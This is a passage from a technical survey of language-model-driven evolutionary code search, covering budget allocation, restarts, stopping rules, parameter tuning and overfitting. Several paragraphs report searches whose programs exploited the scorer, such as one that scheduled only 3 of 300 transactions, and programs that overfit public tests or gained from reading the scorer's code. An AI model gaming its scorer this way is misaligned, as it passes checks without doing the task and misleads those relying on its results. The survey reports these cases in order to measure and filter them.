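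When predicting the survival of lung cancer patients, the system rejected a higher-scoring approach because its predictions were uncalibrated, and built another that kept test data out of training. The new approach raised the C-index, the probability of correctly ranking which of two patients survives longer, by 0.051 over an established method. In a study of tears in the aorta, the system withdrew a claim about DNA contacts that its evidence did not support. A tournament between written hypotheses has no equivalent step, because the judge has no results to check.

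Other systems, such as *EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026), still depend on models throughout. *EvoSci* evolves the concepts from which a model builds research problems, and uses a reviewer model's feedback to decide which concepts survive. Its main tests use simulated peer reviews and pairwise comparisons in which a model is told that a top conference accepted one idea and rejected the other. *EvoSci* outperformed competing systems on ten topics, but this result has the same limits as Co-Scientist's rising ratings.

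### Do model judges pick ideas that later succeed?

Direct evidence is scarce, but Huo and colleagues, citing earlier work, conclude that higher-ranked ideas do not reliably give stronger results when implemented. This agrees with the Co-Scientist tests, where reviews of recent papers performed weakly, with a best AUC of 0.597.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is correct, review scores for correct and incorrect hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, and a laboratory tests the top-scoring tenth. If the judge has an AUC of 0.597, about 16% of the tested hypotheses would be correct, compared with 10% if the laboratory chose at random. With an AUC of 0.9, the share would be 56%. The weak judge is still useful if each experiment costs $10,000 and the ranking costs a few hundred dollars, because it raises the expected number of successes by about 60%, but it doesn't justify skipping the experiments.

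The same numbers show why a few laboratory successes can't settle the question. Showing that the weak judge beats random choice, at the usual standards of statistical evidence, would take more than 400 experiments on its picks and as many on random ones. For the strong judge, it would take only about a dozen of each. Co-Scientist's eight single-drug tests included no random picks, and EvoScientist runs only its top idea, so neither can show how the rejected candidates would have done. Anyone who uses a model judge should also run the same experiment on a few randomly chosen candidates and record the results for both groups.

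Several checks on the judge are possible before any experiment. Every match can run twice, with the order of the hypotheses reversed the second time. If the judge's pick often changes, it is responding to position. A judge from another developer can repeat part of the tournament, and human experts should look first at the places where the two judges disagree most. The most informative check is to have the judge rank hypotheses whose outcomes became public after its training data ended, with web search restricted to papers that predate those outcomes. If it can't separate the successes from the failures, a longer tournament won't help.

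## Dividing a fixed budget between new attempts and revisions

Each model call in the loop can either write a new answer from the problem alone or revise a stored one. New answers need only short prompts and don't inherit earlier mistakes. Revisions keep earlier progress, but their prompts are longer, so fewer of them fit in the same token budget.

### What independent samples buy

Best-of-N reaches a target with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single answer reaches it. A 95% chance of success takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) answers, or roughly 3/p. When p = 0.01, it takes 299 answers.

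If scores are graded and follow a bell curve, the average best score rises very slowly with N:

| Answers drawn | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

Suppose one-shot programs for the 26 circles averaged 2.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 would score about 2.53 and the best of 1,000 about 2.56. Real scores can level off sooner because they can't exceed the score of the best possible layout. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) drew 8,000 independent programs from GPT-5-mini for each of five tasks. Doubling the sample from 4,000 to 8,000 raised the best score by 0.00% on the 26 circles, about 0.4% on two scheduling tasks, 1.4% on the Heilbronn triangle and 3.6% on a data-transfer task called Cloudcast.

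### What revisions add

Suppose a good program needs three improvements, and a call has a 0.1 chance of finding each one. A fresh answer contains all three with probability 0.1³, so finding one takes 1,000 calls on average. A loop that finds the improvements one after another and keeps each one needs about 10 calls per improvement, or 30 in total. If the chance of finding each improvement is p, then k improvements take an average of 1/p^k fresh answers or k/p revisions.

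Longer prompts reduce this advantage. If a revision uses r times as many tokens as a fresh answer, revising uses fewer tokens overall only when r is below 1/(k·p^(k−1)).

| Improvements needed | Chance of each per call | Fresh answers | Revisions | Highest r at which revising pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 37 | 10 | 3.7 |

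With r = 6, revising does much better than generating fresh answers in the third row, where 30 revisions use as much of the budget as 180 fresh answers. It does worse in the other three rows.

The advantage also depends on the score rising with each improvement. With a pass-or-fail scorer, programs with none, one or two of the improvements all score zero. A loop that replaces its parent only when the score rises therefore keeps revising the seed and again needs 1,000 calls. A loop that accepts ties can still accumulate improvements, but it can also lose them, because the score doesn't drop when a revision undoes one.

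*Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) describes an extreme case. The task was to find a short path through every open cell of a grid, using a sequence of moves that reads the same forwards and backwards. The scorer gave zero to any path that broke a rule, so a path covering 90% of the cells scored the same as one covering none. Ellis and Castro ran 286 searches with ten different models or model combinations and three search methods, producing more than 120,000 programs, and every program scored zero. Most of the programs were serious attempts, and 93% used a standard graph search. Ellis and Castro recommend partial credit for covered cells but did not test it.

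### The token price of a tested program

A fair comparison of searches uses tokens per tested program, which is the token budget divided by the number of programs tested. The budget has to include tokens used by calls that write no program, such as summaries and novelty checks, and by answers that fail to run.

Oved and colleagues measured token use in 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve (an island search that changes its behaviour when progress stalls). Each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the search and the task. An independent answer used 4,000 to 6,000, and on average one evolved program used as many tokens as 5.7 independent answers. The main reason is that each prompt contains the program to change and part of the archive, and both grow during a run.

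They then gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that exploited the scorer, including one that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 pairings of search method and task, and fell slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle task, it won by 23% to 28%.

Correcting for the sixfold difference in token use lowered the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07, because extra samples add so little by that point. A lead of a few per cent can still be large. In packing 26 circles, a 4% lead adds about 0.1 to the sum of the radii, a hundred times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the old record. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, evolution's average lead at equal tokens was 30%, so its value depends on the model as well as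 the task.

### Letting the scores choose: AB-MCTS

A search can also decide call by call whether to start afresh or revise. Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, do this with adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS). Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of attempts and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. Here each node holds an answer, and its children are revisions of that answer. Standard versions give every node a fixed number of children, while AB-MCTS can always add another. In the simpler of its two forms, called AB-MCTS-A, each call works as follows:

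1. Start at the root, which holds only the problem.
2. From the scores so far, form one probability distribution for the score of a new answer written from this node, and another for the score reached by continuing from its existing children.
3. Draw one random value from each distribution and choose the option with the higher value, a method called Thompson sampling.
4. If the new answer wins, ask the model for it. At the root this is a fresh attempt, and anywhere else it is a revision of the node's answer.
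5. If continuing wins, choose one of the children in the same way and repeat from step 2.
6. Score the new answer and update the distributions along the path that led to it.

Suppose three fresh answers have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and two revisions have scored 0.50 and 0.60. Each option starts with a flat beta distribution, and each score s adds s to the distribution's first parameter and 1 − s to its second. The means are then 0.35 for fresh answers and 0.53 for revisions, and the search tries a fresh answer on about 28% of calls. If revisions keep scoring higher, that share falls but never reaches zero. The other form, AB-MCTS-M, fits a statistical model in which the branches share some parameters, so the scores of existing branches also inform its estimate for a new one.

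Inoue and colleagues gave each method 128 calls per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-4o solved on two sets of programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| One chain of revisions | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| Tree search, five children per node | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
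| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9 | 40.6 | 12.3 |
| AB-MCTS-A (bell-curve scores) | 39.1 | 40.2 | 13.0 |

AB-MCTS was slightly ahead on the programming problems and behind independent answers on the puzzles. In a longer test on the puzzles with DeepSeek-V3, it overtook independent answers as the budget grew to 512 calls. Its clearest advantage is that it avoids the worst result on any task without requiring users to know in advance whether fresh answers or revisions work better.

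Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test on 120 harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. With 250 calls to o4-mini per puzzle, AB-MCTS found a correct program for 27.5% of them and independent sampling for 23%, a difference of about five puzzles. Even if AB-MCTS solved every puzzle that sampling solved, a gap of five would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Adding two other models raised the share above 30%, but when the system had to pick two answers to submit, it solved only 19.2% of the puzzles. Both tests count calls rather than tokens, which favours AB-MCTS because its revision prompts are longer.

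### Eight searches with 600,000 tokens each

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison at equal tokens. It tests searches on the 40 problems of ALE-Bench, which come from programming contests where nobody knows the best possible answer. Each search could use its programs' results on a few public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the programs, and each search had 600,000 tokens per problem, including reasoning tokens. Xu and colleagues committed to their predictions before each experiment.

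FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own system, works in short attempts of up to six turns. Each turn's prompt contains the attempt's best program, the latest program if it was worse, and their test results. Later attempts start from the best program found so far, and the system also writes short notes for its own use. Independent refinement uses the same kind of attempt but starts each one from the problem statement. Sequential refinement is a single long chain. AIDE keeps a tree of programs and mostly improves the best one. The versions of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve are ports that Xu and colleagues adapted to count every call against the same budget.

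| Search | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score, 5 public cases | Score, 50 public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 6,300 | 1,426 | 1,399 |
| AB-MCTS-A | 70 | 8,600 | not run | 1,562 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1,560 | 1,562 |
| AIDE | 47 | 12,800 | 1,429 | 1,493 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 14,600 | 1,542 | 1,557 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 16,700 | 1,458 | 1,489 |
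| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,200 | 1,402 | 1,412 |
| OpenEvolve port | 26 | 23,100 | not run | 1,362 |

The scores are averages over problems, in the contest site's performance points. AB-MCTS-A and OpenEvolve ran in a later batch, where independent refinement scored 1,563 and FlashEvolve scored 1,531.

With five public cases, FlashEvolve beat the ShinkaEvolve port by 140 points and best-of-N by 116. Independent refinement beat the same two methods by 158 and 133. All four leads are statistically significant. Best-of-N tested the most programs but never revised one, while the archive searches revised programs but had the budget for only a few. Short refinement revised programs and still tested more of them than the archive searches did.

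The rules that FlashEvolve adds to plain refinement did not clearly help. In a separate test with five runs per search, starting later attempts from the best program added 41 points, which is within the noise. This is consistent with Yang and Shi's finding that building on the best candidate matters, because independent refinement also builds on the best program within each attempt. AB-MCTS-A spent about 40% of its calls on new programs. It scored 41 points below independent refinement under a more lenient scoring rule (p = 0.011) and 1 point below under the official rules. Choosing between new programs and revisions at each call therefore gave no gain over fixed six-turn attempts.

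The archive's higher token use per program explains only part of its disadvantage. In an earlier batch, the ShinkaEvolve port tested 47 programs with 1.2 million tokens, while FlashEvolve tested 39 with half as many tokens. The port still scored 108 points lower, so its programs also brought smaller gains on average. Inspiration programs filled 46% of the port's prompts, and 20% of its calls for a changed program produced nothing to test.

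Equal token budgets favor best-of-N over refinement, because best-of-N uses more of its tokens on output, which costs more than input. On the ten-problem Lite subset of ALE-Bench, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 for best-of-N and $4.40 for FlashEvolve. Best-of-N did worse despite costing about 39% more.

Xu and colleagues also reduced the feedback to the number of valid test cases and the total score. Normally the model also sees the status, score and running time of individual cases, and some error messages. The share of partly failing programs that the next revision fully repaired fell from 52% to 36% in independent refinement and from 57% to 35% in FlashEvolve. Final scores fell by 13 to 42 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so more turns can evidently make up for some of the failed repairs.

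The gaps are less clear in other tests. The table's first two columns give results on CO-Bench, a set of 36 optimisation problems, and on ten contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff, both as percentages of a reference score. The last two columns give results on ALE-Bench with two other models, in performance points under the lenient scoring rule.

| Search | CO-Bench | New contests | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
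|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 84.8 | 75.2 | 1,578 | 1,843 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 85.4 | 62.1 | not run | not run |
| Sequential refinement | 86.6 | 65.2 | 1,523 | 1,834 |
| AIDE | 87.6 | 75.1 | 1,480 | 1,876 |
| Independent refinement | 87.4 | 73.2 | 1,656 | 1,868 |
| FlashEvolve | 89.4 | 77.2 | 1,635 | 1,874 |

FlashEvolve clearly beats the port on both CO-Bench and the new contests, but its lead over best-of-N is not clear on either, or with either of the other models. With GPT-5.2, only independent refinement clearly beat best-of-N, by 78 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, all five searches finished within 42 points of each other. FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-N is clear only when Xu and colleagues pool benchmarks or models.

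They state several further limits. FlashEvolve's 116-point lead over best-of-N is 260 points on the ten problems they used to develop it and 67 on the other 30, where it could be chance (p = 0.17). With three runs per search, they can detect differences of about 61 points on ALE-Bench, so they would miss smaller effects of the individual rules. They built the ports themselves, and the ShinkaEvolve port was still improving at 1.2 million tokens. Larger budgets also give much better results. ALE-Agent, which makes about a thousand programs per problem, reached 1,879 on the Lite subset at $100 per problem, while FlashEvolve scored between 1,442 and 1,504 there for about $4.

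### When to restart

Let X be the number of rounds a run needs to reach a target, and suppose the loop abandons every run after L rounds. Each run then takes min(X, L) rounds and succeeds with probability P(X ≤ L), so the expected number of rounds until success is

E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L).

If 30% of runs reach the target in exactly five rounds and the rest never do, restarting unsuccessful runs after five rounds takes 5/0.3 ≈ 17 rounds on average to reach the target. Restarting them after 20 rounds takes (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20)/0.3 ≈ 52. Restarting after four never succeeds. The best cutoff depends on how the number of rounds needed varies between runs, which nobody knows at the start of a search.

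Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, estimated how long each run should last before starting a new one. They used 52 runs, 49 of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which a language model wrote programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. Half the runs found their best program by round four, although some had ended by then. With a total budget of 20 rounds or more, splitting it into runs of 10 to 20 rounds worked about as well as the best mixture of run lengths chosen in hindsight. Single-round runs did clearly worse, and 30-round runs also did worse.

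If the right length is unknown, the Luby schedule is a safe choice. Its run lengths are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, each multiplied by a fixed unit. After every two runs of one length comes a run of twice that length, so the schedule spends about equal effort on each length. For any distribution of X, its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best fixed L. Siboni and colleagues simulated it from their recorded runs:

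| Target reward | Best restart length in hindsight | Rounds needed with that length | Restarting every 30 rounds | Luby schedule, unit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 21 | 20.2 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 19 | 76.0 | 140.0 | 110.8 |

Across five targets, the schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many rounds as the best fixed run length. With a unit of one round, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because too many runs ended after the first round. The unit should therefore be long enough for a few revisions.

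A loop can also restart when progress stops. FlashEvolve ends an attempt that started from the best program after two turns without improvement. If the attempt never beat the best program, the next one is a restart, in which the model is asked for a substantially different algorithm and sees a one-line description of the best program but not its code. A restart gets at least three turns, and then ends after three turns without improvement.

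In Xu and colleagues' tests, neither the early stops nor the restarts changed the score by more than chance could explain. Restarts used 32% of the attempts' tokens but produced only about one in nine of the new best programs. This comparison is somewhat biased against restarts because they come late in a run, when improvements are rarer.

One failure suggests that a loop should revise a stored program only if that program has passed at least one test case. On one ALE-Bench problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine runs, the first program it kept had passed no public test case. Later programs that also passed none could not replace it, and every attempt to revise it ended after two turns. With this rule added, two of three new runs found a valid program.

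### How many runs, and how many revisions at a time

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to split a budget between separate runs and rounds per run, with up to 40 runs of 200 rounds. The best split varied with the search method, the task and the budget, but the paper's most striking examples are weak evidence for this. With 800 programs on PRISM, a scheduling task, the best split was 4 runs of 196 rounds for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 rounds for OpenEvolve. But EvoX's expected score there was 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with forty, so the split hardly matters. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best run length was 40 rounds, but its best programs were the ones that skipped transactions.

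There is stronger evidence that several runs help. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, the best of 40 EvoX runs scored 19% higher than the average run, but used 40 times the budget of a single run.

Within a run, the loop can draw many revisions of one parent before it chooses the next. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, draw 64 or 512 revisions of the best program per round and keep only the best result. Larger rounds are easier to run in parallel but update the parent less often. With 512 per round, a 20-billion-parameter model reached 2.635983 on the 26 circles after 14 rounds, or about 7,200 answers. This method beat repeated edits of the seed on the circles, on average over three runs, and matched them on a problem about sums and differences of sets. Both methods put one program in each prompt, so counting answers is a reasonable substitute for counting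 tokens here.

The number of revisions can also change during a run. *TurboEvolve* (2026) generates more candidates per call when the search has stalled and fewer while it is improving. Its mathematical argument assumes that extra candidates help more during a stall, which is plausible but is also what needs to be shown.

### When to stop

The whole search should stop when the expected gain from another call is worth less than the call costs. For independent answers with bell-curve scores and standard deviation σ, if the best score so far is z standard deviations above the mean, one more answer raises it on average by

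σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ its cumulative probability. This is 0.083σ at z = 1, 0.0085σ at z = 2 and 0.0004σ at z = 3. If a call costs as much as a gain of 0.0085σ is worth, the search should stop once it has an answer two standard deviations above the mean, which takes about 44 answers on average.

In practice, the search must estimate the mean and spread as it goes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) does this with confidence bounds. On two sets of chat requests, with a model scoring the answers, its rule matched the average score of best-of-N using 15% to 35% fewer answers.

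Revisions need a different estimate, because the distribution of scores changes whenever the parent does. A simple one is that after n calls without an improvement, the chance of improvement per call is very likely below 3/n. After 300 such calls, the chance is very likely below 1%, so the next improvement would take more than 100 further calls on average, or at least $11 at FlashEvolve's price of about 11 cents per program.

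## Reading a run: repeated work, tuning and overfitting

A search that has gone 300 calls without an improvement may have nothing left to find, or it may have spent those calls repeating earlier work. The curve of best scores looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the programs and their parents, prompts and test results.

### What to record

Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset contains such records from 121 runs. The runs cover four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five models and 16 tasks (six mathematical problems and ten ALE-Bench programming contests). Each run had 100 rounds. A companion package, EvoReplay, can rerun any stored program or prompt.

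| Record | Contents | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Task, framework, model, seed, budget | Whether a result depends on the framework or the model |
| Candidate | Full source code, round, score | Repeated lines, and constants worth tuning |
| Test result | Output, errors, running time | Whether new programs crash or just score lower |
| Parent link | Parent and type of change | How many steps led to the best program |
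| Prompt | The exact text the model received | Whether the same prompt would bring the same gain again |
| Test environment | Scorer command, software, time limits | Whether an old program still gets its old score |

A typical run used 1.7 million input tokens and about 535,000 output tokens, or roughly 9 megabytes of text in total, so there is little reason not to store everything.

Test results are the first thing to read when a run is stuck. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) ran the same greedy search ten times and got very different final scores, because some runs stopped improving early. It diagnoses a stuck run by looking at the parent, which is the program the run keeps changing, and at why no change improves its score. If most new programs crash, the model needs better error messages or a debugging step. If they run but score lower, the search probably needs a different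 parent.

### Few steps to the best program, and some luck in each

Pelleriti and colleagues traced each run's final best program back to the seed. The median line of descent had six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contests, so about 95 of every 100 programs were not ancestors of the winner. Some of those programs may have served as inspirations, and best-of-N also discards all but one of its answers. But revising beats sampling afresh mainly when improvements build on each other, and in these runs typically only four to six did. A line of one or two steps after 100 rounds would mean the loop is working much like best-of-N from the seed.

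To see how much each step depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 record-setting programs and sent the prompt behind each one to a model ten more times. Nearly all the resulting programs ran, and almost none matched the original text. The median replay reached 0.76 of the original score. They took this as evidence that the gain is broadly reproducible.

That ratio is hard to interpret without the parent's score. On the 26 circles, 0.76 of the record is about 2.0, well below the 2.541 of a plain 5 × 5 grid. In another case the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but the paper labels the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that they mostly returned to the parent program. A better measure is the share of the gain that a replay recovers:

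(replay score − parent score) / (original score − parent score).

Replays should score lower than the original program on average, even with a good prompt, because the loop selected the original for its high score. If several of ten replays recover most of the gain, the prompt is productive and worth more samples, but if none does, the original was a lucky sample.

### Which edits help

A model judge labelled every edit in EvoTrace with one or more of nine types. Its labels exactly matched a researcher's blind labels on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits. Changing constants was the most common type, but other types raised the score more often. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this with odds ratios, which divide the odds that an edit with a given label improved the score by the odds for edits without it. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The ratio was 3.58 for adding or removing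 an outside software library, 1.61 for making the code more efficient and 1.55 for replacing a core part of the algorithm. If 20% of edits without the label improved the score, these ratios would mean that 47%, 29% and 28% of edits with it did.

The figure for libraries is the least certain. It comes from only 104 of some 10,500 edits, and the judge and the researcher agreed poorly on this label alone. The comparison also doesn't control for how good the parent program was, and weak parents are easier to improve. Changes to constants were still 1.27 times as common among the ancestors of the final best programs as among all edits, so tuning does contribute. Whether a language model should do the tuning remains an open question.

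### The tuning test

Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by handing the constants of a mid-run program to an ordinary optimiser:

1. One model call lists up to eight constants worth tuning, with a range for each.
2. A script moves the constants that pass its checks into a block at the top of the program. The median program had six.
3. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings, runs the scorer 24 times. The first eight settings are random.

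Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one Heilbronn triangle run, 100 rounds of search reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the run reached 0.886.

On the mathematical problems, 24 scorer runs and one model call could replace much of the later search. The earlier search had produced the program that the optimiser tuned, so the test doesn't show that searching was unnecessary. The paper doesn't report the same test on the original seeds, which would show how much the search had added by that point. The final program was also compared without tuning, and it might have improved with tuning too.

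### Tuning inside the loop

Tuning only at the end can't recover a good program that the loop has already discarded because its constants were badly guessed. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, therefore tunes every candidate before the loop compares it with the current best. The model writes a program with gaps for the constants and gives a range and a first guess for each. An optimiser, CMA-ES, then fills the gaps using about 100 test runs. In a simulated game where players either gather apples or clean a shared river, one program had the worst score in its group with the model's own constants (−0.10) and the best after tuning (0.58).

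| Hardest version of each task | Model alone | Tuning one fixed program | Model and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting cloud machines before a deadline (cost, lower is better) | $126.9 | $124.4 | $120.5 |
| Sending data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | $213.3 | $317.4 | $168.7 |
| River game (welfare, higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The model made only three proposals in each search, so a longer plain search might have found good constants without help. The advantage disappeared where the model's guesses were already close to the best values, and it shrank from about 10–20% to 5–10% when GEPA proposed the programs.

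If one test costs a fraction c of a model call, running B tests per candidate adds a fraction B × c to the cost of each call. Gallego puts c between 1/1,000 and 1/100, so 100 tests add 10% to 100%. *TIDE* (2026) likewise treats numerical tuning as using no tokens. When a test takes hours, tuning every candidate is impractical, and it is better to tune only a few top programs. Gallego also warns that a stronger tuner overfits more, which makes held-out cases more important.

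### Code that comes back

Pelleriti and colleagues also checked how often an added line of code was identical to one deleted earlier in the same lineage. The median share was about 30%, and the share rose over time in 118 of 121 runs. In one Heilbronn run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line returned within five rounds, was removed four rounds later and returned again five rounds after that.

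The 30% figure overstates the waste. According to the paper's appendix, it also counts lines that differ from deleted ones only in their numbers or comments. Undoing a bad change counts as repetition too, although it is the right thing to do. Part of the rise occurs simply because deleted lines accumulate during a run, which makes a common line, such as a lone closing bracket, more likely to match one of them. The share is more useful for comparing runs on the same task than for measuring wasted budget.

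A run can also repeat itself while the program text keeps changing. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had models change programs repeatedly, and some chains of changes used only one or two basic program structures in 300 steps. The experiment used a small special-purpose language and does not show how far selection by score would counteract the effect.

This suggests two simple filters. The loop can strip comments and spacing from each new program and skip the test if an identical program is already on file. It can then replace every number with a placeholder and compare again. A match here means only the constants have changed, so the program should go to the tuner instead of back to the model. Like the similarity filter of Lange and colleagues, both filters save testing but not the tokens used to write the program. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest saving those tokens too by showing the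 model what earlier rounds deleted, but they did not test this.

### Remembering what failed

If a loop adds a summary of every attempt to its prompt, the prompt soon fills with failures. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, argue that this keeps the model close to ideas that have already failed. Their system groups experiments by general idea. When an idea has too many experiments, a model condenses them into a short summary, and when there are too many ideas, it drops the least promising. A permanent log of everything tried lets the model avoid testing a dropped idea again.

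PACEvolve also detects stalls. Let sₜ be the lowest error so far at round t and r the target. The progress in a round, and its running average, are

Rₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ)/(sₜ₋₁ − r) and mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Rₜ.

R is the share of the remaining gap that the round closed. On the circles, with a target of 2.636, going from 2.50 to 2.52 closes 15% of the gap, while going from 2.60 to 2.62 closes 56%. With β = 0.9, the average falls to a tenth of its value after 22 rounds without progress. When the average drops below a threshold, the search either returns to an earlier state and removes the later history from the prompt, or brings in material from another island. The rule needs a target, which must be guessed if the best possible score is unknown.

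Yan and colleagues tested each system on recovering a hidden equation from data, with ten runs of 1,000 rounds each. The table shows the base-10 logarithm of the error, so a value lower by 1 means a tenth of the error.

| Search | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
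| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

The two-island version's mean is 0.71 below OpenEvolve's, which corresponds to an error about a fifth as large. The ranges suggest standard deviations of about 1 for both, so the lead is roughly one and a half standard errors and could be chance. PACEvolve also makes extra calls to propose, sort and prune ideas, so equal rounds don't mean equal tokens. Its ablation results fit what each part was meant to do. The pruned memory improved the average and best runs but left the worst ones stuck, while backtracking improved the worst runs and made the best slightly worse.

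Other tests of memory gave mixed results. EvoTrias, the system in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), stores short notes on attempts and asks for new directions when progress stops. On a signal-filtering task, the full system scored 0.733 over three runs. It scored 0.719 without the notes, a loss smaller than the spread between runs, and 0.704 without the new directions, a clearer loss. When the coding agent read the whole history and steered the search itself, the score was 0.639, against 0.760 for the standard system in the same experiment. The agent's token use per candidate grew by 70% to 86% during a run, compared with 13% to 20% for the standard system.

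In the much shorter runs of Xu and colleagues, notes took 6% of the tokens and did not raise the score. Of the numerical claims in the notes that could be checked, 94% matched the logs, but the next attempt carried out only 39% to 54% of the notes' recommendations. Memory probably matters more over 1,000 rounds than over 40 programs. Memory can also be kept between runs, as in *EvoMem* (2026), which stores successful changes and retrieves relevant ones in later runs. It had better efficiency or scores in most of the settings it tested.

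### Public scores and held-out scores

Pelleriti and colleagues took the contest programs from 30 runs and rescored them on ALE-Bench's hidden cases. By their count, the hidden score rose in nine runs, fell in nine despite a better public score, and did not change in the other 12. They write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but according to the counts in their table, three did.

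In the contest ahc024, both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve improved their public scores, but on the hidden cases OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Each change is as large as the average score of a good search on this benchmark. Outside the long contests, a program that fails one hidden case scores zero, so most likely OpenEvolve ended with a valid program and ShinkaEvolve with an invalid one. The other drops, six of which were under 70 points, look more like gradual overfitting.

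The public score predicts the hidden score better when there are more public cases. For best-of-N, Xu and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.45 with one public case to 0.80 with 50. Choosing the final program on five cases instead of 50 lowered each search's result by 10 to 35 points. Removing a 10% allowance on the time limit lowered it by a further 9 to 25, so it is worth rejecting programs that finish only just in time.

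Letting the search read the test cases is a more direct route to overfitting. Ai and colleagues ran three systems on the signal-filtering task, with and without access to the scorer's source code:

| Gain from seeing the scorer, average of three systems | Score |
|---|---|
| Cases used in the search | +0.093 |
| New cases of the same kinds | +0.052 |
| New kinds of signal and noise | +0.009 |

About half the gain carried over to similar cases, probably because the code also shows what the task rewards, and almost none carried over to new kinds of cases. Held-out cases should therefore include some that differ from the search cases as real inputs will. The loop can rescore its best program on them every ten rounds or so, keeping the results out of the prompts and parent selection. If the held-out score falls while the search score rises, the first thing to check is whether the program now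 fails outright on some input. If it still runs on every input, the search needs more varied cases, and the loop should rescore its stored programs on those before it picks another parent.

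## Comparing the loop with a single prompt

Even a well-run loop makes tens or hundreds of model calls, so the first comparison to make is with one call to the same model. Both use chain-of-thought reasoning and few-shot examples, but the examples differ. A good single prompt shows correct answers to other problems, whereas a loop's stored candidates are the model's own, often flawed, attempts at the current problem.

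Calling a model many times can help even without a loop or a checker. In a majority vote, a program draws N independent answers and returns the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A vote over 16 answers is right about 23% of the time, but a vote over 64 is right only about 11% of the time, because the model's most common answer is more likely to win as the number of votes grows. A program that can check answers succeeds if at least one of the 16 is right, which has probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%. Much of a loop's advantage over a vote comes from the checker.

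### Mind Evolution

Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, describe Mind Evolution, a Google DeepMind system that evolves plans written in ordinary language. They tested it on three tasks. TravelPlanner asks for a trip of three to seven days that fits a budget and preferences such as cuisine. Trip Planning asks for a route through several cities with direct flights and a fixed number of days in each. Meeting Planning asks for a day's schedule that meets as many friends as possible. A plan for any of these is much easier to check than to write. The search works as follows:

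1. The model writes five independent plans from a prompt that includes solved examples.
2. A program scores each plan by subtracting points for broken constraints and writes out what is wrong.
3. In a single call, the model plays a critic, Jane, who analyses the plan and its faults, and an author, John, who writes a better one. Each conversation produces four plans.
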